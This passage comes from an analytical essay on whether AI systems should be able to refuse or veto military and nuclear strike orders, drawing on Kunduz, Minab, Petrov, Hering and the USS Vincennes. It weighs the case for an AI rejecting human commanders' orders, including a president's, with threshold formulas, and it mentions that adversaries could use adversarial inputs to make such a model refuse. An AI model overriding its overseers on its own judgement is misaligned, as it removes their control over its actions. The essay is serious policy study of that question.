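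5. The ground team asked the crew to "soften" the target. The crew asked what this meant, and the reply was to destroy anything that might impede the Afghan troops. The sensor operator then complained to the rest of the crew that the man relaying the instructions was being very vague.
6. The ground commander authorised the strike under self-defence rules, saying later that he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire close to the target. The gunship's crew could see the convoy about 9 km from the target, with nobody attacking it.
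7. At 02:07 the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Nobody there acknowledged the message or checked the location, and the gunship opened fire a minute later.

The charity phoned a military headquarters at 02:19 to say that the hospital was under attack. Headquarters staff asked the gunship's crew about their target but did not tell them to stop, and the gunship fired for another 19 minutes.

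The crew had plenty of time for a check. They had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and had recently refuelled, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that the target was not time-sensitive. In the formula's terms, holding fire for ten minutes would have done almost no harm, since the convoy had barely started its journey. The ground commander misjudged both the target and the urgency. An AI that could refuse to fire and had access to the convoy's position could have corrected the mistake about urgency, even without any information about the hospital.

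The AI could have caught the first mistake without distinguishing doctors from fighters. If it had carried the no-strike list, it could have compared the hospital's coordinates with the guns' aim point. Even without the list, it could have detected that the guns were aimed hundreds of metres from the coordinates in the request. An AI that only looked for signs of the Taliban might have approved the strike, because half of the hospital's 130 patients on 30 September were wounded Taliban fighters, whom the law of war protected from attack.

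Passive refusal, which lets the order-giver repeat the order, would probably not have been enough. The crew asked the ground team for clarification at least five times, about the compound, the gate, the word "soften", the rules of engagement and the building to hit. The ground team couldn't see the target, but it answered each time and the strike moved forward. An AI would have needed to reject the order until someone supplied evidence from another source, such as a matching set of coordinates.

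The military adopted part of this remedy. According to the Press Herald, General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, said that aircraft must now have the no-strike data loaded in advance. The armed forces disciplined 16 people (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*). US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the commander in Afghanistan did not consider this a war crime because the errors were unintentional.

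### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the mission's report.

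The Pentagon's findings are known mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, so they are less certain than the published record on Kunduz. The officials said the site had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from the rest of the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted buildings. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

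American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. It helped them do in minutes much of the target preparation that used to take hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. No one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. But officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to notice old or contradictory intelligence. The software did not perform that check. After the strike, Palantir added tools that look for facts that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the tools said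 they had already found some anomalies.

A stricter threshold alone would not have saved the school. An AI that trusted the database might have rated the site 99% likely to be military and approved the strike under a 95% threshold. To refuse, it would have had to check how old the information was and whether any other system contradicted it. It could then have lowered its confidence or required a recent image before the launch.

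Waiting for that image would have done little harm if the building itself was the target. The main drawback would have been the loss of surprise. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and soldiers or equipment inside a real military building might have left before a second attempt. That is a fair reason to strike many places at once, but it doesn't make every delay harmful. If each false refusal led to two deaths, as in the earlier example with an 80% chance of striking later, an AI would have to block 75 justified strikes to do as much harm as one mistaken strike that killed 150 people. With 1,000 targets, that would be roughly one strike in 13.

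### Targets that cannot wait

Critics of easy refusal say these examples leave out the most urgent strikes. A mobile missile launcher may fire and drive off within minutes. Infantry who call for air support may already be losing people, and a senior enemy commander may visit a house for an hour and then disappear for months. An AI that treated all three cases as ordinary offensive strikes could cause deaths by requiring more certainty than anyone can get in time.

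Striking a launcher that is about to fire is much like the defensive missions in the previous section. Suppose its missile would kill 20 people, but the vehicle might instead be a lorry carrying two civilians. No later strike can stop the missile after launch, so M is 20 and the threshold is 2/22, or about 9%. If air defences would save half of the likely victims, M is 10 and the threshold is about 17%. Anyone who accepts a minimum of 50% for attacks on people would still hold fire at either level, and would accept some deaths from real missiles as a result.

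Civilians nearby raise the threshold further, because the strike would kill them whether or not the vehicle was a launcher. Let C be the number of bystanders who would die. Going ahead is better when

p > (W + C) / (W + M).

With eight bystanders, two people in the lorry and 20 lives at stake, the threshold is 10/22, or about 45%. This calculation covers only expected deaths, so the attacker must still judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive under Article 57.

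Troops under fire are the strongest argument against easy refusal, and Kunduz provides some of the evidence. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, the ground force and its headquarters directed 22 air strikes in and around the city between 29 September and the evening of 2 October, 13 of them in self-defence. On the last afternoon, the Taliban attacked the ground force's position from two directions, and the aircraft supporting it used up all its ammunition. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the Special Forces team had been fighting for five days. Some of those earlier strikes may well have saved soldiers who could not have waited for a lengthy check. However, the investigators who reviewed the strikes also found confusion about the rules for using force, so not every strike was necessarily sound.

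The formula can include the soldiers who die while the AI or its operators check the target. Call their expected number L, counting only the deaths that an immediate strike on the right target would prevent. Then

M = (1 − r) × V + L.

Suppose a unit is losing one soldier every five minutes to fire that seems to come from a particular house. If it is the wrong house, a strike will kill five civilians. Assume that the attackers will stay where they are, so r is 1 and the only loss from waiting is L. Four soldiers would die during a 20-minute check, giving a threshold of 5/9, or about 56%. An average of 0.4 soldiers would die during a two-minute check, giving a threshold of about 93%.

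A fast check allows the AI to demand much more certainty without abandoning the soldiers. The AI can insist on comparing coordinates with a no-strike list in almost any battle, because this takes seconds. Finding an analyst to study old satellite pictures may take hours, so the AI should insist on it only when nobody is likely to die in the meantime.

Delay can also endanger the aircrew. If they leave and come back, they may face air defences that are now alert, and a gunship that circles for another hour gives the enemy more time to aim. These losses belong in L too. But a 1% chance of losing a crew of ten adds only 0.1 to M, which hardly changes the threshold when a mistake could kill 42 people.

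The brief chance to kill a commander is different because people won't necessarily die during the delay. Suppose his death would save ten lives and the attackers have only a 10% chance of finding him again, so holding fire loses nine lives on average (M = 9). If he is in a house with eight relatives, the strike will kill them even if the identification is correct. If a mistaken identification adds only one wrongful death, that of the man targeted, the threshold for firing is (1 + 8)/(1 + 9), or 90%. Killing the commander may also save fewer than ten lives, since the enemy may soon replace him. A short window alone is not a good reason to accept weak evidence about who is in the house.

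Someone has to estimate r and L, and the person requesting the strike has a reason to exaggerate the urgency or may honestly misjudge it. At Kunduz, the ground commander said he believed a convoy was under fire when it was 9 km away and safe. An AI should therefore apply the lower threshold only when it has independent evidence of the danger, such as the position of the troops or video of the launcher raising its missile. If communications have failed and it cannot get that evidence, it has to choose between risking the troops and risking the people in the building. A designer can reasonably favour the troops when the likely mistake would kill few civilians, but not when the building might be a hospital.

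## Refusing a nuclear order: the case for and the case against

There seems to be a very strong case for letting crews and machines refuse a nuclear order, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile and a wrongful launch might start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. The main objection is that refusal could weaken deterrence, which is the main purpose of nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on the enemy expecting retaliation, and he may stop expecting it if he learns that a crew or a machine might refuse to launch.

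Some writers therefore want more refusal, while others want crews to carry out every valid order. A third group says AI should have no part in the decision.

### Doubting a warning, checking an order and refusing one

"Refusing to launch" can refer to three different acts. An officer may doubt a warning that the enemy has attacked. A crew may fail to authenticate an order, and so have no reason to think it is real. Or a crew may refuse an order it knows is authentic. Only the third is disobedience, and an AI would need different information for each.

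Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when its satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, because he thought the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. This was thin evidence, but he was right. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's job was to judge the report. He had received no order to launch and had no missiles to fire, although he is famous as the man who refused to launch.

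An AI in Petrov's place might have noticed that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. It would have had a harder time in November 1979, when a training tape loaded into a live American warning computer set off a false alarm. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would show in one. Someone had to look beyond that data to find a reason to doubt the warning.

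Authentication establishes only who sent an order. The US president carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that proves his identity. A crew that receives the wrong codes has no valid order to refuse. Comparing codes doesn't require AI, and a match doesn't show that the order is lawful, that it rests on a true warning, or that headquarters hasn't since cancelled it.

In 1973, while training to launch Minuteman missiles, Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an authentic launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. His question is still hard to answer from inside a launch centre, because the codes would match even if the president were insane. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program doesn't cover the president. Lin describes it as a continuous evaluation of people who handle nuclear weapons for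 signs of trouble such as mental disorder, drug misuse or debt.

### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver used the always/never dilemma to explain how governments control their nuclear weapons. Under what he called assertive control, political leaders keep the codes and locks themselves. This makes an unauthorised launch difficult, but an enemy who kills the leaders may also prevent retaliation. Under delegative control, officers can launch on their own, which makes retaliation more certain but increases the risk that an officer will launch without permission.

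Later writers have applied the dilemma to computers and AI. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) divides it into positive control, which ensures that the weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, and negative control, which ensures that nobody can use them without explicit presidential authorisation. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) restates it as a security policy for computer systems, under which authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch.

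Both versions use "never" to rule out only unauthorised launches, so a launch ordered by an insane president with the right codes would satisfy them. Hering's question therefore falls outside the dilemma as officials state it, and a crew's refusal of such an order would count only as a failure of "always".

An AI that could refuse authentic orders would extend "never" to launches that the president has authorised but that are unlawful or senseless. Unlike code locks and two-person rules, which restrain the people below the president, it would restrain the president, so it would be as much a change in who governs nuclear weapons as a safety device.

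### The case for refusal

The earlier nuclear example assumed that a wrongful launch would cause a million deaths (W) and wrongly holding fire would cause 1,000 (M), which gave a threshold of about 99.9%. But nobody knows how many people a wrongful launch would kill. Suppose it has a 90% chance of killing a million people and a 10% chance of setting off an exchange that kills 500 million. The average is about 51 million deaths, nearly all of them from the less likely outcome. With M still at 1,000, the threshold rises to 99.998%. If a nuclear winter is also possible, the threshold is higher still.

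The legal case for refusing doesn't depend on such estimates. In *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders* (2018), the law professor Anthony Colangelo starts from the Nuremberg Charter, which rejected the defence that a person was only following orders. He argues that since people can be punished for carrying out an illegal order, they have a duty to disobey it. The duty applies only when the order is "manifestly unlawful", such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors. Colangelo concedes that military command would fall apart if soldiers could disobey whenever they thought an order debatable.

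He then argues that many nuclear orders would be manifestly unlawful. A nuclear weapon has a far larger blast than a conventional one. Its radiation makes survivors ill for life and makes helping them almost impossible. It may also cause famine and lasting psychological harm. So using a nuclear weapon near civilians, when conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military aim, would breach the rules on distinction, proportionality and necessity so plainly that anyone who knew the facts should refuse the order.

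Colangelo accepts that a small nuclear weapon might be legal if used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. *Manifestly Unlawful* (2023) goes further on the war in Ukraine, finding that no Russian nuclear strike on a Ukrainian city, at sea or on a remote part of the battlefield could be lawful. It advises Russian commanders to refuse orders for any of these strikes.

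Senior officers have stressed different duties. C. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has written that American troops are bound to question illegal orders and ultimately to refuse them. In July 2017 Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, was asked at a conference whether he would launch a nuclear attack on China if President Trump ordered it. Colangelo (2017), in *Would the Military Really Have to Obey a Trump Command*, reports that Swift promptly said yes, citing civilian control of the military. The two officers don't strictly contradict each other, since Swift may have assumed the order would be lawful. If he did, his prompt answer shows how readily a commander can make that assumption.

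The duty to disobey also sets a much lower bar for launching than the cost formula does. Under the formula, a crew should launch only if the order is at least 99.9% likely to be justified. A crew that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders will obey an order that has an even chance of being unlawful. Grimal and Pollard, whose scheme for a refusing AI is discussed in earlier sections, think this standard is too weak for a machine. They want the AI to work more like a military lawyer and also check national rules and possible alternatives.

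The duty to refuse also depends on what people know. Colangelo holds them liable only if they had enough information to recognise an illegal order, and the president's advisers and Strategic Command are more likely to have it than a launch crew underground. The crew doesn't receive a file on the target with a list of conventional alternatives. An AI installed beside them would have no more information than they do unless someone gave it that file.

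### First use and retaliation

Colangelo's most important exception is the belligerent reprisal. Under this controversial doctrine, a state that has suffered a serious violation of the laws of war may break those laws itself to make the enemy stop. The reprisal has to be a last resort and proportionate to the original violation, and it must end when the violation ends. A state can't carry one out before the violation happens. If conventional weapons can't stop an enemy that has already launched an illegal nuclear attack, a nuclear reply that would otherwise be a crime may be justified.

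The duty to disobey is strongest when a state orders the first use of nuclear weapons and weakest when it orders retaliation for a nuclear attack. Deterring a nuclear attack depends on the threat of retaliation. A designer could therefore preserve more deterrence by making an AI much readier to refuse first use than retaliation, rather than equally ready to refuse both.

Nuclear deterrence doesn't fit the rules on reprisal perfectly, because a reprisal has to aim at making the enemy comply, whereas much nuclear deterrence threatens plain punishment. The United States also promises to protect Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, and that promise includes the possibility that it might use nuclear weapons first. The AI would also have to know whether an attack had really happened. Nuclear explosions on a country's own soil are hard to mistake, but a government that launches on warning, before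 the enemy's missiles land, may start a war while believing it is responding to one. If Petrov's superiors had believed the satellite warning and ordered a launch, the Soviet crews would have received an authentic order to retaliate for an attack that hadn't happened.

### The case for certain execution

Supporters of certain execution start from the fact that a counterstrike saves few lives once the enemy's warheads have landed, unless it destroys missiles the enemy was holding back. An AI that applied the threshold formula when the order arrived would find a small M and an enormous W, and would refuse. An enemy who knew this would have little to fear, so a known chance of refusal can do harm even if no order ever comes.

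How much harm depends on how close the enemy is to attacking. Let G be what he would gain from an attack, L what he would lose if his victim retaliated, and q the probability he gives to retaliation. He attacks if

G > q × L.

If L is a hundred times G, even a 2% chance of retaliation deters him, so a fall in q from 100% to 90% makes no difference. If G is 95 and L is 100, the same fall would make him attack. Few governments would see gain and loss as that close. A government that expected to lose a war and its own power might, because it would have little left to protect.

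So designers have to judge refusal as a standing policy, instead of one order at a time. Let a be the yearly chance of a wrongful launch order, s the share of such orders that the AI would stop, and d the amount by which the AI raises the yearly chance of an enemy attack. If a wrongful launch and an enemy attack would do about equal harm, the AI is worth having when

a × s > d.

Suppose wrongful orders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and the AI would stop 80% of them. It would then prevent an average of 0.8 wrongful launches every 10,000 years. If the chance of an enemy attack without the AI is 1 in 1,000 a year, or an average of 10 attacks every 10,000 years, refusal is worthwhile as long as it increases attacks by less than 8%. Nobody can measure any of these numbers, and refusal would be worthwhile under some reasonable guesses but not others.

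Some evidence suggests that people find a threat more believable when nobody can refuse to carry it out. In *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe a survey experiment with more than 100 sitting British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In one version people controlled the launch, and in the other an automated system would fire when it detected NATO forces coming to help. With the automated system, the public was over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. Most participants kept the same view in either case.

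That is a modest effect on survey answers, and because the experiment removed human choice entirely, it doesn't measure the effect of a 10% chance of refusal. Certain execution can also benefit an aggressor, as it does in the scenario, where the automatic threat helps an invader.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make retaliation more certain. According to Lawfare's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, someone had to switch it on before its sensors would look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they found any, the system tried to contact the country's leaders, and if no one answered, the decision to launch passed to a designated official. Even a state that badly wanted certain retaliation left the final decision to a person who could refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz report that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United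 States to have its own Dead Hand.

### One model or many

How much refusals weaken deterrence also depends on whether the launchers refuse together. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines, and each refuses 10% of valid orders. On average, nine fire when ordered to. If the refusals are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least seven fire and a one in ten billion chance that none does.

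Now suppose that all ten boats run the same AI model and receive the same order. They will tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In the extreme case, all ten fire 90% of the time and none fire the other 10%. The average is still nine boats. But if the missiles from one boat could destroy an enemy's largest cities, boats that err independently deter him about as well as perfectly obedient ones, while boats that share a model give him a one in ten chance of escaping retaliation.

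With wrongful orders, the advantage is reversed. Suppose each AI mistakenly obeys 10% of them. If the AIs on ten boats err independently, the chance that at least one boat fires is 65%. With a shared model the chance is only 10%, but all ten boats would fire if it erred.

| Ten submarines | Valid order: chance that nothing fires | Wrongful order: chance that something fires |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
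| Two independent models, five boats each | 1% | 19% |
| One shared model | 10% | 10% |

The choice between one model and many thus poses the always/never dilemma again. Using different models on different boats protects the ability to retaliate but makes a wrongful launch more likely. If a single boat's missiles would bring on a full nuclear war, the shared model is much safer against wrongful orders. If the harm is instead proportional to the number of boats that fire, the two arrangements are equally bad, because one boat fires on average in each.

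An enemy may be able to make the shared model refuse. Avin and Amadae point out that attackers can craft inputs, called adversarial examples, that reliably make a trained model give the wrong output, and in 2019 they knew of no robust fix. An enemy with a copy of the model could search for an input that makes it refuse, then send that input while attacking. The chance of refusal would then climb from 10% towards 100% during the attack. Avin and Amadae also imagine a state using automated propaganda and forged videos to make its rival's decision makers less likely to answer an attack. The same forgeries could influence a refusing AI if it used news or intelligence reports to judge whether an order made sense.

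Human crews aren't fully independent of one another either, since they share training and doctrine, but an enemy can't copy a crew and rehearse against it many times.

### The submarine that loses contact

Grimal and Pollard apply their scheme to a hypothetical case involving a submarine. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one orders a nuclear attack. The order passes through strategic command to a submarine commander and to a general who oversees at least two other launch sites. Then all communications fail. The submarine commander has an authentic order, but headquarters may have changed it since. Grimal and Pollard compare him to the officers in the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*, who argue over whether to launch when they have a second message they can't read.

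Their AI would first authenticate the order, then check for evidence of a military target or signs that the target was the civilian population. Next it would consider the alternatives. If it had established before contact was lost that the president's side had tried every other suitable way to defeat the enemy, it would let the order through. If another weapon would achieve a similar result, it should stop the launch, at least until someone could find out more about the order. If it found nothing wrong, the crew would have to launch.

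The AI would struggle to answer Hering's question. Grimal and Pollard admit that insanity, blackmail or treachery in the person giving the order would be hard to detect from a submarine. They assume that safeguards higher in the chain of command already deal with this. That assumption is optimistic for the United States, where the president can order a launch without any other official's agreement.

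When the AI does object, they want passive refusal, the word of caution that leaves the decision with people. They add that it helps a commander without discounting his experience and rank. But this is inconsistent with the article's conclusion, which says that the AI "could, would, and should abort a nuclear launch" if its checks raise any red flags. Passive refusal is the better guide to their view because it is the option they argue for.

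This scenario is hard for passive refusal, which relies on the person who gave the order being able to repeat it, because nobody can reach the president. If the AI waits for the president to repeat the order, its warning effectively blocks the order. If the commander can overrule the AI instead, the commander alone decides whether the order is carried out.

Suppose a commander would launch on any authentic order unless the AI warned him, and the AI warns about 80% of wrongful orders and 10% of valid ones. If he heeds one warning in five, he stops 16% of wrongful launches and 2% of valid ones. If he heeds nine in ten, he stops 72% and 9%. Supporters of refusal therefore gain little if he usually ignores the warnings, while supporters of certain execution have good reason to worry if he usually heeds them. It is hard to predict how often he would heed them. Lin notes that people often defer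 too much to computers, whereas Grimal and Pollard stress that a submarine commander's whole training has taught him to follow orders strictly.

Warnings work better if the commander can tell good ones from bad. A bare risk score gives him nothing to check, but a message such as "a second transmission arrived four minutes after the order and we could not decode it" shows him what is wrong and what to try next.

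An AI that can only object to a launch order can still make a wrongful launch more likely, because a commander may take its silence as approval. Suppose that without an AI he would stop 30% of wrongful orders. With one, he stops 60% of those it objects to but only 10% of those it doesn't. If the AI objects to 80% of wrongful orders, he stops 50% of them, up from 30%. If it objects to only 30%, he stops 25%, fewer than he would have stopped alone.

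Passive refusal works best close to the president, who can answer a query in seconds. Grimal and Pollard would prefer to put it there anyway. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, puts the traditional time for deciding how to answer an incoming strike at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and says manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut it to less than ten. Either leaves time for a short query, which could catch a misread target or an order based on a warning that radar has since contradicted. It would not stop a president who understands the objection and repeats the order, which is the case Hering had in mind.

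### Keeping AI out of the decision

Many specialists would give AI no role in accepting or refusing a launch order. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says the decision must remain a human responsibility because machines can't replicate moral judgement or common sense. He worries more about AI shaping the intelligence a leader sees, without the leader knowing it, than about a machine with launch authority, which governments can easily forbid. An AI that could refuse orders would depend on much of the same intelligence, so it could repeat the leader's mistake instead of catching it.

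Singer's objections are more practical. Nobody has data from nuclear wars to train a system on, and engineers still struggle to build AI that an opponent can't manipulate. He also thinks that leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives to a machine, whatever language models do in simulated crises. That argument applies just as well to a veto, because a president who won't let a machine start a nuclear war is unlikely to let one overrule him.

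Lin is more open to AI near the weapons, as long as it strengthens human control. He suggests that it could sift the Personnel Reliability Program's records and flag worrying ones for a person to review. It could also help identify people at the entrance to a weapons site, for example by the way they walk. Either use could keep a dangerous person away from a warhead without requiring the AI to judge an order.

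Governments have mostly sided with human control, but their statements are short and omit a lot of detail. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. According to the Chinese government's account, which Lin quotes, Presidents Biden and Xi stressed in November 2024 the need to "maintain human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement isn't binding. Shanahan adds that American diplomats had put similar language about nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI, but that the final version omitted it.

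Congress followed with a provision in the defence act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. Singer lists the section among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but this part is only a statement of policy and carries no penalty. The policy still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision.

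Progress since then has been slow. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, but Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it. The article, which relies on the South China Morning Post, also says that Russia, China and the United States discussed an agreement around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

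The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems must not decide on major military operations by themselves. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* noted that he mentioned no written text, no definition of a major operation and no way to check compliance. According to Lin, checking may be impossible because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running.

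The pressure to put AI into launch decisions seems low for now. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### Would a veto breach human control?

Nearly all these statements are about preventing a machine from launching nuclear weapons. Whether a statement allows a machine that could only block a launch depends on its wording.

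The text of section 1638 partly supports permitting an AI veto, since a veto is compatible with the principle that nothing can launch without positive human action. But an AI that wrongly rejected a real order would damage the validation of messages from command authorities, which the section also protects. Read literally, the Biden-Xi statement covers the decision "to use" nuclear weapons, not a machine that prevents their use. Britain's promise to maintain "human political control" of its weapons at all times is harder to reconcile with a veto, because a prime minister who can't fire the weapons doesn't fully control them. The American promise to keep a human in the loop for executing a president's decision raises the same problem.

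Machines already block launches. A weapon with a code lock won't arm without the code, but people still control it, because they chose the condition in advance and anyone with the right code can meet it. But an AI that weighs the lawfulness of an order reaches a judgement that its designers didn't make and may not be able to predict.

On the most sensible reading, a veto respects human control if a named person can override it in time and can see the reasons for it. That rules out preventative refusal, which blocks similar orders afterwards, unless someone can lift the block. Lin criticizes the phrase "in the loop" by imagining a leader at the end of an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation. The leader has no other information, and so is in the loop but has no real basis for a decision. A person who can override a veto but can't see the reasons for it is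 in much the same position.

Much then depends on who holds the override. If the president does, the AI can correct his mistakes but can't stop him from doing something he intends. If another official does, an unfit president needs that official's agreement whenever the AI objects, and most of the protection comes from the official. A government could get this protection without an AI by requiring a second person's consent to any first use of nuclear weapons. That person might also fail. Modern Diplomacy's *The Ultimate Test of Illegal Orders* (2025) warns that the defence secretary, the national security adviser and others around an irrational president could be part of the problem.

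## The view that defence needs restraint: the USS Vincennes in 1988

A captain whose ship seems to be under air attack may have less than a minute to think of an objection, while an official who has to approve a nuclear strike may have several. The officers who could correct the captain are working under the same pressure. Supporters of restraint conclude that a second check is most useful in defence. They accept that urgency makes missing a real attacker more harmful. But urgency also makes a crew worse at judging who is attacking, and a crew that mistakes an airliner for a fighter can kill hundreds of people.

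The threshold formula doesn't guard against this, because it relies on an accurate estimate of how likely the target is to be hostile. Suppose a frightened crew feels 95% sure that each aircraft in a group is hostile, when only half of them are. The crew could apply the right threshold for a possible airliner, about 89%, and still fire on every one. Raising the threshold to 99% won't help much if the crew soon feels 99% sure. Checking the evidence that made them sure would help more.

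The best-documented case is that of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with the data tapes from the ship's computers.

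### The seven minutes

The crew expected trouble. Iraqi missiles had hit the USS Stark the year before. On 25 June, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared. The crew had also received warnings of a possible attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The task force had instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing unless an aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, so the crew could fire on an unidentified aircraft if they thought it was behaving like an attacker.

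That morning the ship's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. The tapes and testimony give the following sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

1. 06:47. Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar detected it 47 miles away. The sailor in charge of identification looked for it in the airline timetable and didn't find it. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, blames the delay, a difference in time zones and the darkness of the ship's combat information centre.
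2. 06:49. The crew began sending radio warnings to the aircraft. Nobody answered.
3. 06:50. The same sailor saw an IFF reply with a military code that Iranian F-14s used, and announced an F-14. The ship's forward gun jammed. To bring the other gun to bear, the crew turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.
4. 06:51. With the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship told headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned back. The admiral in command agreed but said to warn it first. An officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.
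5. 06:52. At 20 miles Rogers held fire, because the crew had detected no radar signals of the kind an F-14 gives off.
6. 06:53. At about 15 miles, a petty officer who passed on tracking information began to report that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing through 11,000 feet.
7. 06:54. Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past the minute. Two missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 8 miles from the ship.

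The false F-14 identification began with the operator's IFF equipment, which displayed replies from an area he had to select by hand. He left it set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on towards the ship. Weather conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The reply was in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and the operator attributed it to the airliner. The ship's main computer, which matched replies to tracks automatically, recorded only the airliner's own code, 6760, in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use.

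The aircraft's silence was also weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seemed. The crews had learned in their arrival briefing that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency, yet the Vincennes sent more than half of its warnings on it. From 06:51 those warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter", so even an airline pilot who heard them would have thought they were for someone else. Airliners could at least reply on the civil distress frequency. In June a British Airways crew had answered a similar warning, turned as the warship asked, and nearly hit another airliner. But Fogarty thought that the pilot of Flight 655, busy with the climb and talking to air traffic controllers, probably wasn't listening to the civil distress frequency.

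### Reports of a descent

The contradictions between the crew's accounts and the tapes were so large that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist.

| Moment | Crew's account | Ship's recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | Military IFF code | Civil-type code only |
| 25 to 20 miles away | Descending | Climbing, from 8,400 feet |
| 15 miles away | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Shortly before launch | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending | 12,000 feet, 380 knots, climbing |

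The medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously reject or distort information that doesn't fit. After someone announced an F-14, the petty officer who later reported the descent queried the aircraft's IFF again and got only the civil-type code. He still reported an F-14. Another sailor read out the warnings on the military frequency, which gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000. He later recalled telling his colleagues that it had started to descend when it was between 25 and 20 miles away.

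Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, they could reconcile almost any evidence with that belief. An F-14 could approach with its radar off, so the lack of radar signals didn't rule one out. Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and flown along civil air corridors, so those didn't rule one out either. The aircraft was about 3 miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide, and Rogers counted this against it because other airliners had kept to the centre line. Little except a reply, a turn or a clear report of its altitude could still have changed his mind.

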